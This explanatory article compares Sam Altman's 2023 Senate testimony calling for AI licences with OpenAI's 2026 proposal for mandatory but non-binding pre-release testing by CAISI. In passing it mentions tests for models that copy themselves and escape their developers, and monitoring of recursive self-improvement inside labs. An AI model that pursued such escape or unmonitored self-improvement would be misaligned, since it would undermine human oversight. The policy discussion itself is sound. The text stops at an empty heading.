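# Sam Altman on AI Licensing: From His 2023 Senate Testimony to His 2026 Case Against Pre-Release Approval

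## Who is Sam Altman, and what are licensing, approval and testing of AI models?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches young start-ups, from 2014 to 2019, and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. This biography comes from Senator Richard Blumenthal's introduction of him at a May 2023 hearing, published in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman told the senators at that hearing that a nonprofit governed OpenAI. By April 2026 the company was called OpenAI Group PBC, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Two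 months later OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing, according to Rozen's Reuters report, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

At the 2023 hearing, Altman suggested that the US government might require licences and tests for AI models above a certain level of ability. He also proposed a government agency to issue licences and hold companies to standards, as GZERO Media reported.

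In June 2026 he went to Washington with what sounds like nearly the opposite request. OpenAI said he would argue against any rule requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, and would ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing of models. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released the same week, called for compulsory tests of the most capable models but would give the testers no power to stop a release.

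The difference between these two positions depends on what a few terms mean, and people in the debate use them loosely. The Next Web's article on the June visit, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, uses "sign-off", "approval gate", "mandatory licence" and "pre-clearance" for what seems to be one idea.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label once newer ones surpass it. When Altman testified in 2023, OpenAI's latest model was GPT-4, and he told the senators that the company had spent more than six months testing it before release. By September 2026, OpenAI's newest models were much more capable. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, cited the abilities of one of them, Astra, as a reason for new laws. He wanted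 frontier rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and to exempt start-ups and small developers.

A licence is government permission that a developer must hold to build or release a model, and that the government can take away. With a driving licence, for example, the state tests the driver, who may then take any number of trips in any number of cars, and a court can suspend the licence after a conviction for drunk driving. Altman's 2023 statement covered both the "development and release" of models, so such a licensing rule could in principle apply to a company before it had a finished model.

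Pre-release approval is narrower than licensing. It means that a model may not be released until the government approves it. New medicines in the United States are regulated this way. A drug company submits its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration and cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. The approval covers only that drug, so the company's next one has to go through the process again. A licensing system can include this kind of approval but doesn't have to, since a regulator could license a company and let it decide whether to release each model.

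Pre-release evaluation means testing a model before release, without deciding whether it may be released. Similarly, a home inspector may report a cracked foundation, but the buyer can still buy the house, even if the law requires an inspection for every sale. Testing of AI models can also be voluntary or compulsory. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes it voluntary. The order encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). OpenAI's paper, also dated 2 June, proposes making testing compulsory once the government's testers have the staff and expertise to carry it out.

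Approval differs from evaluation alone because it includes a veto, the legal power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government's testers may recommend changes, but the developer decides. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models, published a different plan eight days later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary that borrows the title of OpenAI's paper, describes Anthropic's plan as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies aircraft. Under that plan, the government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release that had already happened. Two of the leading developers therefore disagreed in June 2026 about whether the government should have a veto.

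Any of these rules needs a way to determine which models it covers, commonly a capability threshold or a compute threshold. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Many US states similarly treat an electric bicycle as a motor vehicle if its motor keeps assisting above 28 miles an hour. A compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training the model, much as many states require a motorcycle licence for a scooter with an engine above 50 cubic centimetres, however slowly its owner rides it. Compute is easier to measure, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Capabilities take testing to establish, and testers can miss things or disagree. But capabilities are closer to what regulators worry about, since a model that needed little computation may still be dangerous. In his 2023 opening statement, Altman referred to a "threshold of capabilities".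 The 2026 paper also uses capability thresholds and does not propose one based on compute, so the two positions differ less on this point than the headlines suggest.

In an independent audit, a body outside both the developer and the government checks whether safety requirements are met. Similarly, publicly traded companies must have outside accountants examine their books every year. The company pays the accountants, which is a known weakness, but they do not work for its management. While an evaluation examines a model, an audit in OpenAI's sense examines the company, for example whether it follows its own published safety framework and whether its internal controls work. Altman already supported independent audits in 2023. When Blumenthal asked him about independent laboratories that would give AI models something like the nutrition labels on food, he called it a great idea and said independent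 audits were "very important". OpenAI's June 2026 paper asked for a federal framework that would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In September the company backed the independent audits in a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for such a federal mandate, but the June paper had already proposed one, so the new step was backing it in a bill.

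The last term, preemption, means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. For example, federal law prescribes the nutrition panel on a box of cereal and bars states from requiring a different one. States have acted first on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a safety law, SB 53, in September 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI's paper lists it beside similar measures from New York and Illinois. The company wants Congress to turn the common core of these measures into federal law and override the states on frontier safety, while leaving them free to act on matters such as protecting young people. A draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would preempt state regulation for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Preemption can make the rules stricter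 or looser, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state laws.

Most of the 2026 proposals assign testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department. CAISI tests frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under agreements with developers that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as voluntary. The office began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, as MeriTalk reported. Its newest name, CAISSI, follows from an order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*.

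### Sworn testimony and a company statement

The two positions reached the public in very different ways, and this limits how closely anyone can compare them.

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified under oath at a Senate hearing with two other witnesses, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the industry. Senators questioned them in seven-minute rounds. Several sent further questions in writing, and the government published the answers with the transcript. When Senator Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus later said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Blumenthal then invited Altman to respond.

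There is nothing comparable for June 2026, because Altman did not testify. OpenAI issued a statement on Wednesday 3 June about what he would tell lawmakers, so Rozen's report is in the future tense. The company released the policy paper the same day with a short announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), credited only to "OpenAI". The rest took place in private meetings with members of Congress. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told the broadcaster CNBC that his was a "very good, productive meeting" about what a "light touch" framework should look like. The Next Web relied on people familiar with Altman's message for its account of it.

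Without a transcript of the meetings, it is hard to establish whether Altman argued for voluntary or mandatory government testing. The Next Web presented the visit as, in effect, an argument for keeping it voluntary, while OpenAI's paper calls for lawmakers to eventually require it for the most capable models. Both may be accurate if Altman's emphasis in the meetings differed from the paper's, but nobody who wasn't there can check. An earlier version of the Reuters story, also by Rozen (2026), noted that companies had no obligation to change their products after a test and that Altman wanted to keep it that way. The version that the *Miami Herald* carried about two hours later omits that sentence, though it is broadly consistent with the paper. The paper is firmer evidence than the press reports because its wording is fixed and public. However, it is evidence of OpenAI's position, and of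 Altman's only to the extent that a chief executive is responsible for what his company publishes.

The 2023 remarks are certainly Altman's, but in his opening statement he said only that the government "might consider" licensing, which falls short of a finished proposal.

Between these two occasions, Altman also testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, according to a photo caption in Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Fortune's headline on that testimony was *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (2025). By late July 2026 Altman was back in Washington, this time telling reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). At the end of September, Greg Brockman represented OpenAI when Trump met the heads of several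 technology companies and then announced a voluntary safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 8 May 2025 | Altman testifies to the Senate Commerce Committee | Reuters |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute CAISI | MeriTalk |
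| September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs California's SB 53 | Fortune |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI releases its policy paper; Altman meets members of Congress | OpenAI; The Next Web |
| 29 July 2026 | Altman voices support for federal AI legislation | PYMNTS |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules | Lehane |
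| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI backs the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act | CBS News |
| Late September 2026 | President Trump announces a voluntary AI safety pact | TechSpot |

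## What did Altman ask the Senate for in May 2023?

By the end of the hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman had asked for a new federal agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most advanced AI work, and for tests that a model would have to pass before release. His written testimony asked for much less. He made the stronger requests in his answers to senators, one of whom suggested parts of them before he did, so the order of the exchanges matters for judging how firmly he supported each one.

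### The written testimony and the opening statement

Senate witnesses usually submit a long written statement and deliver a shorter one aloud. Altman prepared his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), for the May hearing, although OpenAI's website dates it 22 June, the day he answered the senators' follow-up questions. Most of it describes OpenAI's products and safety work, and his recommendations fill a single paragraph near the end.

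Altman wrote that AI companies, especially those with the most powerful models, should meet safety requirements, such as testing their models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. He wanted a broad range of experts to write the standards and keep them up to date, and he asked policymakers to think about how licensing could work internationally.

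Because Altman suggested "licensing or registration", Congress could have followed this advice by requiring registration alone, which only informs the government that a model exists. He didn't say who would issue the licences, and he mentioned no new agency.

In his opening statement, Altman dropped registration and spoke of "licensing and testing requirements". That sounds firmer, although he also changed "should consider" to "might consider". He still didn't mention an agency.

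### Where the agency came from

Marcus was the first witness to call for a new American agency. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, asked him which part of the government could respond to the dangers the witnesses had described. According to the committee's record, Marcus said that existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could do some of the work. But he thought the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation, because there were many risks and the field moved too fast for anyone to follow part-time. He had also suggested an international agency in an essay for *The Economist*.

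Altman backed Marcus's idea but talked mainly about its international half. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a precedent. He argued that the United States could set standards that other countries would need to adopt, because it had power over the leading companies and only a limited number of chips were good enough to train advanced AI models.

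Senator Lindsey Graham later noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether Altman's tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. Graham then proposed a US agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic". When Graham suggested that the agency should be able to take a licence away, and so put a company out of business, Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

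These questions were leading, Altman answered each in one line, and a witness who wants a senator's goodwill has reasons to say yes, so his answers are weak evidence that the agency was his own proposal. Stronger evidence came soon after, when Senator John Kennedy asked him an open question and Altman put the agency first in his answer.

### Three rules for Senator Kennedy

Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might damage it by rushing to regulate it anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. He then asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day".

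Altman proposed three measures to the Senate. The first was an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence and enforce safety standards. The second was a set of standards based on dangerous capabilities, with "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. The third was a requirement for independent audits, in which outside experts would say whether a model met the standards.

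In this answer, Altman proposed both a licence for the developer's work and pre-release approval of each model, so his proposal included a veto. He didn't say who would hold it. The agency is the obvious candidate, since it would "ensure compliance", but a company might have needed only a clean report from the auditors.

He made similar commitments elsewhere in the hearing. Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid deploying systems with certain capabilities or forbid the harmful acts themselves. Altman said both, and said he believed in "defense in depth", the engineering principle of using several safeguards in case one fails. He told Senator Josh Hawley that what mattered was standards "that a model needs to pass before training". Taken literally, this goes further than his answer to Kennedy, because it would stop a company from building a model at all. But nobody can test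 a model that does not exist yet, so he may have misspoken, or meant tests of the developer's precautions or of its previous model.

Senator Peter Welch came back to the nuclear comparison near the end of the first round of questions. He said that you don't build a reactor without a licence, and you don't build an AI system without a licence and independent testing. Altman called this "a great analogy". The analogy implies strict regulation, because a nuclear regulator gives permission before construction starts.

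When Senator Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release, Altman also described a different route to safety, iterative deployment, in which OpenAI releases models step by step and learns from their use. He said that people and institutions need contact with these systems while they are still "relatively weak and deeply imperfect", partly to work out what regulations they need. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would "not go well". He added that a model must "meet a bar of safety" first, but OpenAI had chosen the bar for GPT-4 itself. No senator pointed out that this approach is in some tension with a government test. If regulators learn what to test for by watching models in use, they will know least about the newest capabilities, which are the ones they would have to approve.

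Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people. The news network Cheddar described the agency as Altman's own proposal.

### Which models would need a licence?

Senator Mazie Hirono couldn't picture a licensing scheme broad enough for a technology with so many uses. One of her worries was a fake photograph of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread widely online. Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images, and Hirono pointed out that this would not need a licensing scheme. He agreed, and said the licence was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He did not know how far away AGI was and said it might take a long time.

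So the licence would not have applied to GPT-4 or anything else OpenAI sold in May 2023, and it would have put no burden on the company until its models improved. The request is also consistent with thinking that current models were tolerably safe and worrying about later ones. It isn't clear from the testimony alone which of these considerations mattered more to him.

Ossoff asked him where to draw the line. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though he wasn't sure it was the best. It would have to change over time, and in particular come down as developers found more efficient algorithms, because a model trained with less computation could then do as much. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought were harder to write but more accurate. He said less capable models could proceed under a lighter framework.

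When Ossoff asked which capabilities, Altman first offered to follow up with a more thoughtful answer. When Ossoff pressed him again, he gave the examples of a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" what people do or believe and one that could help create novel biological agents.

The persuasion example is hard to reconcile with what he had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, Hawley had asked whether language models could be used to sway voters. Altman had called their ability to manipulate and persuade one of his "areas of greatest concern", with an election due the following year. If the models of 2023 could already do this well enough to worry him, a persuasion threshold might have covered them and required OpenAI to get a licence for GPT-4. The biological example fits his account better, because testers could look for a level of help that GPT-4 did not give. Altman was answering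 off the cuff, and Ossoff had told him that he was not making law. But Congress would have had to decide which models needed a licence before it could license anyone.

### No six-month pause

Hawley asked whether AI developers should stop for six months, as an open letter had urged that spring. He described the letter as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders to halt all AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed by then and that the letter applied only to systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4.

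Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. After six months, he said, nobody would know whether to pause for another six or come up with some rules. He wanted safety standards instead of a "calendar-clock pause", though he expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. By his own account, then, a six-month pause would have delayed GPT-5 little, which makes it less likely that he opposed the letter only to protect OpenAI's schedule.

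Nobody on the panel defended a pause in training. Marcus said he had signed the letter calling for one to draw attention to the problem, and that he would rather hold back mass releases until developers had shown their systems were safe. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Senator Cory Booker said that "nobody's pausing", and Blumenthal warned that the country's adversaries would keep going.

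### What could go wrong with a regulator

Welch, who had introduced a bill to create an agency, asked the witnesses about the risks of having one. Altman said an agency might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". It might also impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on start-ups, open-source projects or independent researchers. But he did not want to exempt these smaller groups from all regulation, because a smaller model could still cause "great harm".

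Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to oversee. He feared a system that looked like regulation, achieved little and kept "the little players" out because only big companies could afford to comply. The suspicion that licensing would protect OpenAI from competition follows the same reasoning. Altman's threshold addressed this concern, at least in principle, by exempting small firms below it, but it would not help a new company that wanted to build a model above it. Altman had told Booker that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models anyway, and he saw a benefit in the government having fewer companies to watch.

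Hawley thought that American agencies normally ended up captured, and had for a hundred years. He proposed instead a new federal law guaranteeing anyone harmed by AI the right to sue the companies. "Can't people sue us?" Altman asked. He said that clearer laws would be good, but he did not respond to the point about capture. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he said that they can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. For example, he said, it can deal with a single false statement better than with billions of pieces of misinformation from one source.

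Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as attorney general of Connecticut, objected on the grounds of expertise. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but that "you guys will run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. His examples included the IAEA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Altman and Marcus had just held up as models. More money and better salaries could in principle fix this problem. Hawley's concern about capture is harder to address, because the industry may still capture a well-funded agency full of experts, especially if many of them come from the industry and expect to return to it. Blumenthal then asked about privacy, so Altman never had to say how his agency would avoid either problem.

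### What Marcus and Montgomery wanted

Durbin called the hearing historic because he couldn't remember large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But OpenAI and IBM asked for different things, and Marcus wanted stricter rules than either.

Marcus based his proposal on the FDA. Before a widespread release, a company would have to make a safety case, using evidence to show that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would judge it. An agency would keep monitoring the product after release, with authority to "call things back". Whether a product needed review would depend on how many people it reached, and Marcus repeatedly used the figure of 100 million. Altman's threshold depended on what a model could do, so it would not have covered a mediocre chatbot with a huge audience, which Marcus wanted reviewed. Marcus's plan could therefore have applied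 to the products of 2023. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model use the internet and write code with little supervision, and said that an outside body should check such a product for security risks before release.

Marcus added some details in June in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023). Small research releases would need little more than registration, but examiners could demand more data or further safeguards for large ones. He also wanted AI systems to carry licences and watermarks so that courts could trace who was liable for harm. This purpose differs from Altman's, because a licence used this way works like a car's number plate, which identifies the car after an accident but doesn't show that its driver is competent.

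Montgomery argued for regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or an aeroplane. The rules for each product depend on its purpose, not on the wrench. IBM called its approach "precision regulation", with strict rules for risky uses such as credit and employment decisions, and light ones for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Hirono objected that the same chatbot could write a joke or help with election fraud, so it would be hard to write a rule that separates the uses in advance.

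Montgomery told Graham "I don't think so" about the agency, and said "some of them, potentially, yes" about licences. Booker later got her to agree that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. A week after the hearing, she opposed a new agency more firmly in *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, published in The Hill. She wrote that it would have no idea how to regulate AI on trains because it would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways, and that it would take years to set up. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency" and to create a central office of experts who would advise the other agencies but not regulate anyone.

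This argument works well for trains, loans and hiring, where existing regulators know how to recognize harm. It works less well for the danger Altman had in mind. If a model can help someone make a new pathogen, the risk exists whatever purpose the developer sells the model for, and a user with bad intentions will not seek approval from the relevant agency. Still, Montgomery's point about expertise is close to Blumenthal's, and Altman's proposal needed an answer to it.

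She changed her emphasis on lawsuits too. At the hearing, Blumenthal said the duty of care she had suggested fit the idea of a private right to sue, and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she wrote that IBM preferred enforcement by expert agencies to a private right to sue. She also asked for federal preemption of state laws on the same concerns. Altman did not mention preemption in his testimony.

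### The weeks after the hearing

On 22 May, six days after he testified, Altman published the OpenAI post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any effort above a certain level of capability or computing resources. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed them. That last power amounts to at least a partial veto. Companies could start by following some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then write them into law. The three co-founders also suggested limiting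 how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year, which Altman had not proposed to the senators. Unlike the pause he had rejected, this limit would let development continue at a restricted rate.

The same post says companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It describes the risks of 2023's systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies. This matches what Altman had told Hirono. Although the post calls licences "burdensome" a week after he had asked for them, he wanted them only where he thought the danger justified the burden.

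His written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), followed on 22 June. He gave Kennedy and Durbin identical answers when each asked what rules he supported. He backed "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models likely to be more capable than those already "shown to be safe". He wrote that licences were common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Until new laws took effect, he saw a role for voluntary commitments by companies on matters such as pre-release testing.

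The details in the written version are milder than what Altman had told Kennedy in person. Licence holders "could be required to perform pre-deployment risk assessments" and to adopt strong security and safeguards. Requiring a company to assess its own model is different from requiring the model to pass someone else's test. Altman did not mention a new agency, but he didn't withdraw the idea either. He described how to define the models and how to protect smaller firms as open questions.

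Kennedy had also asked for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before release. Altman replied by describing OpenAI's own procedure, which he called a snapshot. An internal safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. For some risks, the company set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must refuse. For others, staff judged whether their understanding of the danger had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. Altman also enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and the company's measures against them. He gave no pass marks that a government could have used in a licence, and wrote that OpenAI and other developers were still working on standard tests for dangerous capabilities.

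## What did Altman ask lawmakers for in June 2026?

On 3 June 2026, Altman asked lawmakers for more money for testing and no requirement that models be approved before release. OpenAI's policy paper also asked Congress to make the tests compulsory for the most capable models and to impose a set of safety duties on their developers.

### Whom he met

Most outlets listed Altman's meetings before they happened, so confirming each one requires later evidence. There is good evidence that he met both party leaders in the House. Speaker Johnson talked to CNBC about their meeting afterwards. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* includes a short interview with Altman on his way into the office of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, and a photograph in Axios' *Altman warns of "hiccups" with new flagship 5.6 Sol* (2026) shows him talking to reporters after the two had met. Semafor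 also reported meetings with Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and with House Democrats who work on AI policy.

Altman asked for the meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders, which lasted nearly an hour, according to ABC News' *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (2026). They discussed who should own AI companies. Sanders had just proposed that the public take a 50% stake in them. Altman told him that he also wanted the public to hold shares but could not support a stake that large. The meeting therefore provides little evidence of his views on model approvals.

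PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Shape AI Collaborations in Washington Meetings*, citing CNBC, reported that Altman met administration officials at the White House. Nobody seems to have published their names. It was unclear beforehand whom he would see, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

The day before these meetings, Altman wrote on X that Trump's new executive order "gets the balance right", as UPI's *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C* (2026) reported. The order made testing voluntary, while OpenAI was about to call for mandatory testing. Outside Jeffries' office, Altman told Semafor that policymakers could reconcile the order with OpenAI's recommendations, including the one for mandatory review. He said people seemed to have "a very shared view" of what to focus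 on. This exchange is the best available evidence of what Altman thought about mandatory testing that day. It counts against The Next Web's account that he had come to keep testing voluntary, but it is not decisive because the words Semafor quoted do not mention testing.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane was clearer, telling reporters that morning that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, according to a Politico article reposted by Simple News Channel as *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026). "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally," he said.

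### More money and more scientists

OpenAI wanted money for the Commerce Department to expand its testing and hire scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, Reuters reported. Testers need this expertise because a chatbot's instructions for growing a virus may look convincing but fail in a laboratory, and it takes a biologist to recognize that they would fail.

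OpenAI's paper did not say how much money CAISI should get, but it described how CAISI should be set up. Congress would make CAISI permanent by law, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet official. CAISI could recruit quickly and pay competitive salaries under the flexible hiring rules that the government used for CHIPS for America, its programme of subsidies for computer chip factories. AI researchers could join temporarily. Other agencies would lend staff and share data on weapons and cyberattacks, and CAISI would get access to computers cleared for classified work.

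Fatima Faisal Khan, who annotated the paper line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, estimated that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thought experts would be scarcer than computing power at that level of funding, because testing a finished model takes much less computation than training one. She also noted that the people who can test frontier models have mostly worked at the companies that build them. OpenAI's proposal called for recruiting such people but included no cooling-off periods or conflict-of-interest rules. Senators had worried in 2023 that the industry would either outwit a new regulator or capture it. Hiring from the industry reduces the first risk but increases the risk of capture.

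OpenAI also disagreed with the White House about who should run the tests. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump's order gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, while OpenAI preferred civilian scientists at CAISI. Lehane argued that CAISI already had working relationships with the developers. He was also uneasy about the order's secret benchmarks, because a company might not know when a model had become capable enough to need testing. PYMNTS reported that Altman wanted a greater role for OpenAI in CAISI, but the Bloomberg article it summarised described a larger role for CAISI itself.

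### How the compulsory test would work

OpenAI wanted the requirement to begin only once CAISI had enough technical expertise and capacity. It gave no date and did not say who would decide when CAISI was ready, so Congress could pass the law and then wait years for the first compulsory test.

After that, the developer of one of the most capable models would have to submit it to CAISI before releasing it to the public. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk it would pose with them in place. It could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them.

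The law would also give CAISI a deadline. OpenAI did not propose a length, but suppose Congress chose 30 days. If CAISI reported on day 20 that a model needed stronger protection against misuse by hackers, the company could add it or release the model unchanged and publish its reasons. If CAISI had not finished by day 30, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's proposal covers delays caused by shortages of staff or hardware or by "other constraints", so the reason for the delay would matter little.

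Companies update their models often, and fully testing every small revision would take up much of CAISI's time. OpenAI therefore wanted clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. This would protect the iterative deployment that Altman had defended to Senator Coons in 2023. OpenAI left policymakers to set the thresholds. If the thresholds were too high, a company could have an early version tested and then improve it in small steps, none large enough to trigger a second test.

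OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies ban unevaluated frontier systems from government computers and, in sensitive settings, stop buying products that rely on them. Khan considered this one of the more enforceable ideas in the paper, because the government can change its own purchasing without new authority. As worded, though, the ban would not exclude a model that had been evaluated and done badly.

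### The other duties

In addition to CAISI's test, OpenAI wanted developers to have duties copied from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to assess their own models for severe risks, apply safeguards and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. They would also publish their safety frameworks and reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Khan thought Congress could enact this part quickly, since the leading companies already publish such documents. But she objected that each company would decide what to redact, and that nobody would be responsible for settling disputes over redactions.

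Khan's more basic doubt about the yearly independent audits was that hardly anyone is qualified to carry them out. OpenAI wanted CAISI to certify outside assessors and help fund the new profession. Khan suggested that the government could do the audits itself, because there are only about five frontier developers. She argued that private assessors make more sense when there are too many companies for officials to inspect.

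Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as dangerous behaviour by a model or unauthorised access to its weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. OpenAI wanted a legal duty to protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal insiders. OpenAI did not define a critical incident, and Khan warned that defining one could take a long time. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of the incidents the law covers.

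Employees who raised credible concerns about severe risks or broken laws would be protected from retaliation, whether they went to their managers or to a regulator. Khan expected this to be easy to legislate because finance law offers well-tested models. Here too, though, a court would need to know what counts as a severe risk.

On liability, OpenAI wrote that companies should face enforceable consequences for breaking the rules, and it opposed "blanket safe harbors". A safe harbour shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Without one, a developer could comply with every federal requirement and still lose a lawsuit. Khan called OpenAI's position on safe harbours "a stance rather than a standard". OpenAI did not say how careful a developer would have to be, who could sue it, or whether compliance would count in its favour, for example if it had passed its last audit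 before criminals used its model to shut down a hospital's computers.

In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI called the approach "reverse federalism", because the states develop the rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*, the company was meanwhile encouraging important states to pass matching laws, which would give it something close to a national standard even if Congress did nothing.

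### AI that speeds up AI development

OpenAI focused particularly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. OpenAI reported early signs of this in current models and thought it might become the most important frontier safety issue of the next decade.

A test before release is badly suited to this risk because a company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, and may never release it. OpenAI therefore proposed a second kind of check that does not depend on a release. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess how the most capable developers use advanced models internally, how they monitor those models and how well they protect them. The developers would also share their own measurements of progress towards self-improvement.

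These checks would let the government see into development but, unlike the licence Altman suggested in 2023, would not require its permission.

There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement yet, as OpenAI acknowledged when it asked CAISI to develop one. Khan argued that a duty to monitor something cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. She was also concerned that CAISI would develop the methods with the developers and rely partly on their data, so the companies could influence what counts as dangerous even if Congress wrote a neutral law. CAISI probably cannot avoid asking the developers for help, since they have most of the expertise. Khan proposed publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

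### Testing instead of regulation?

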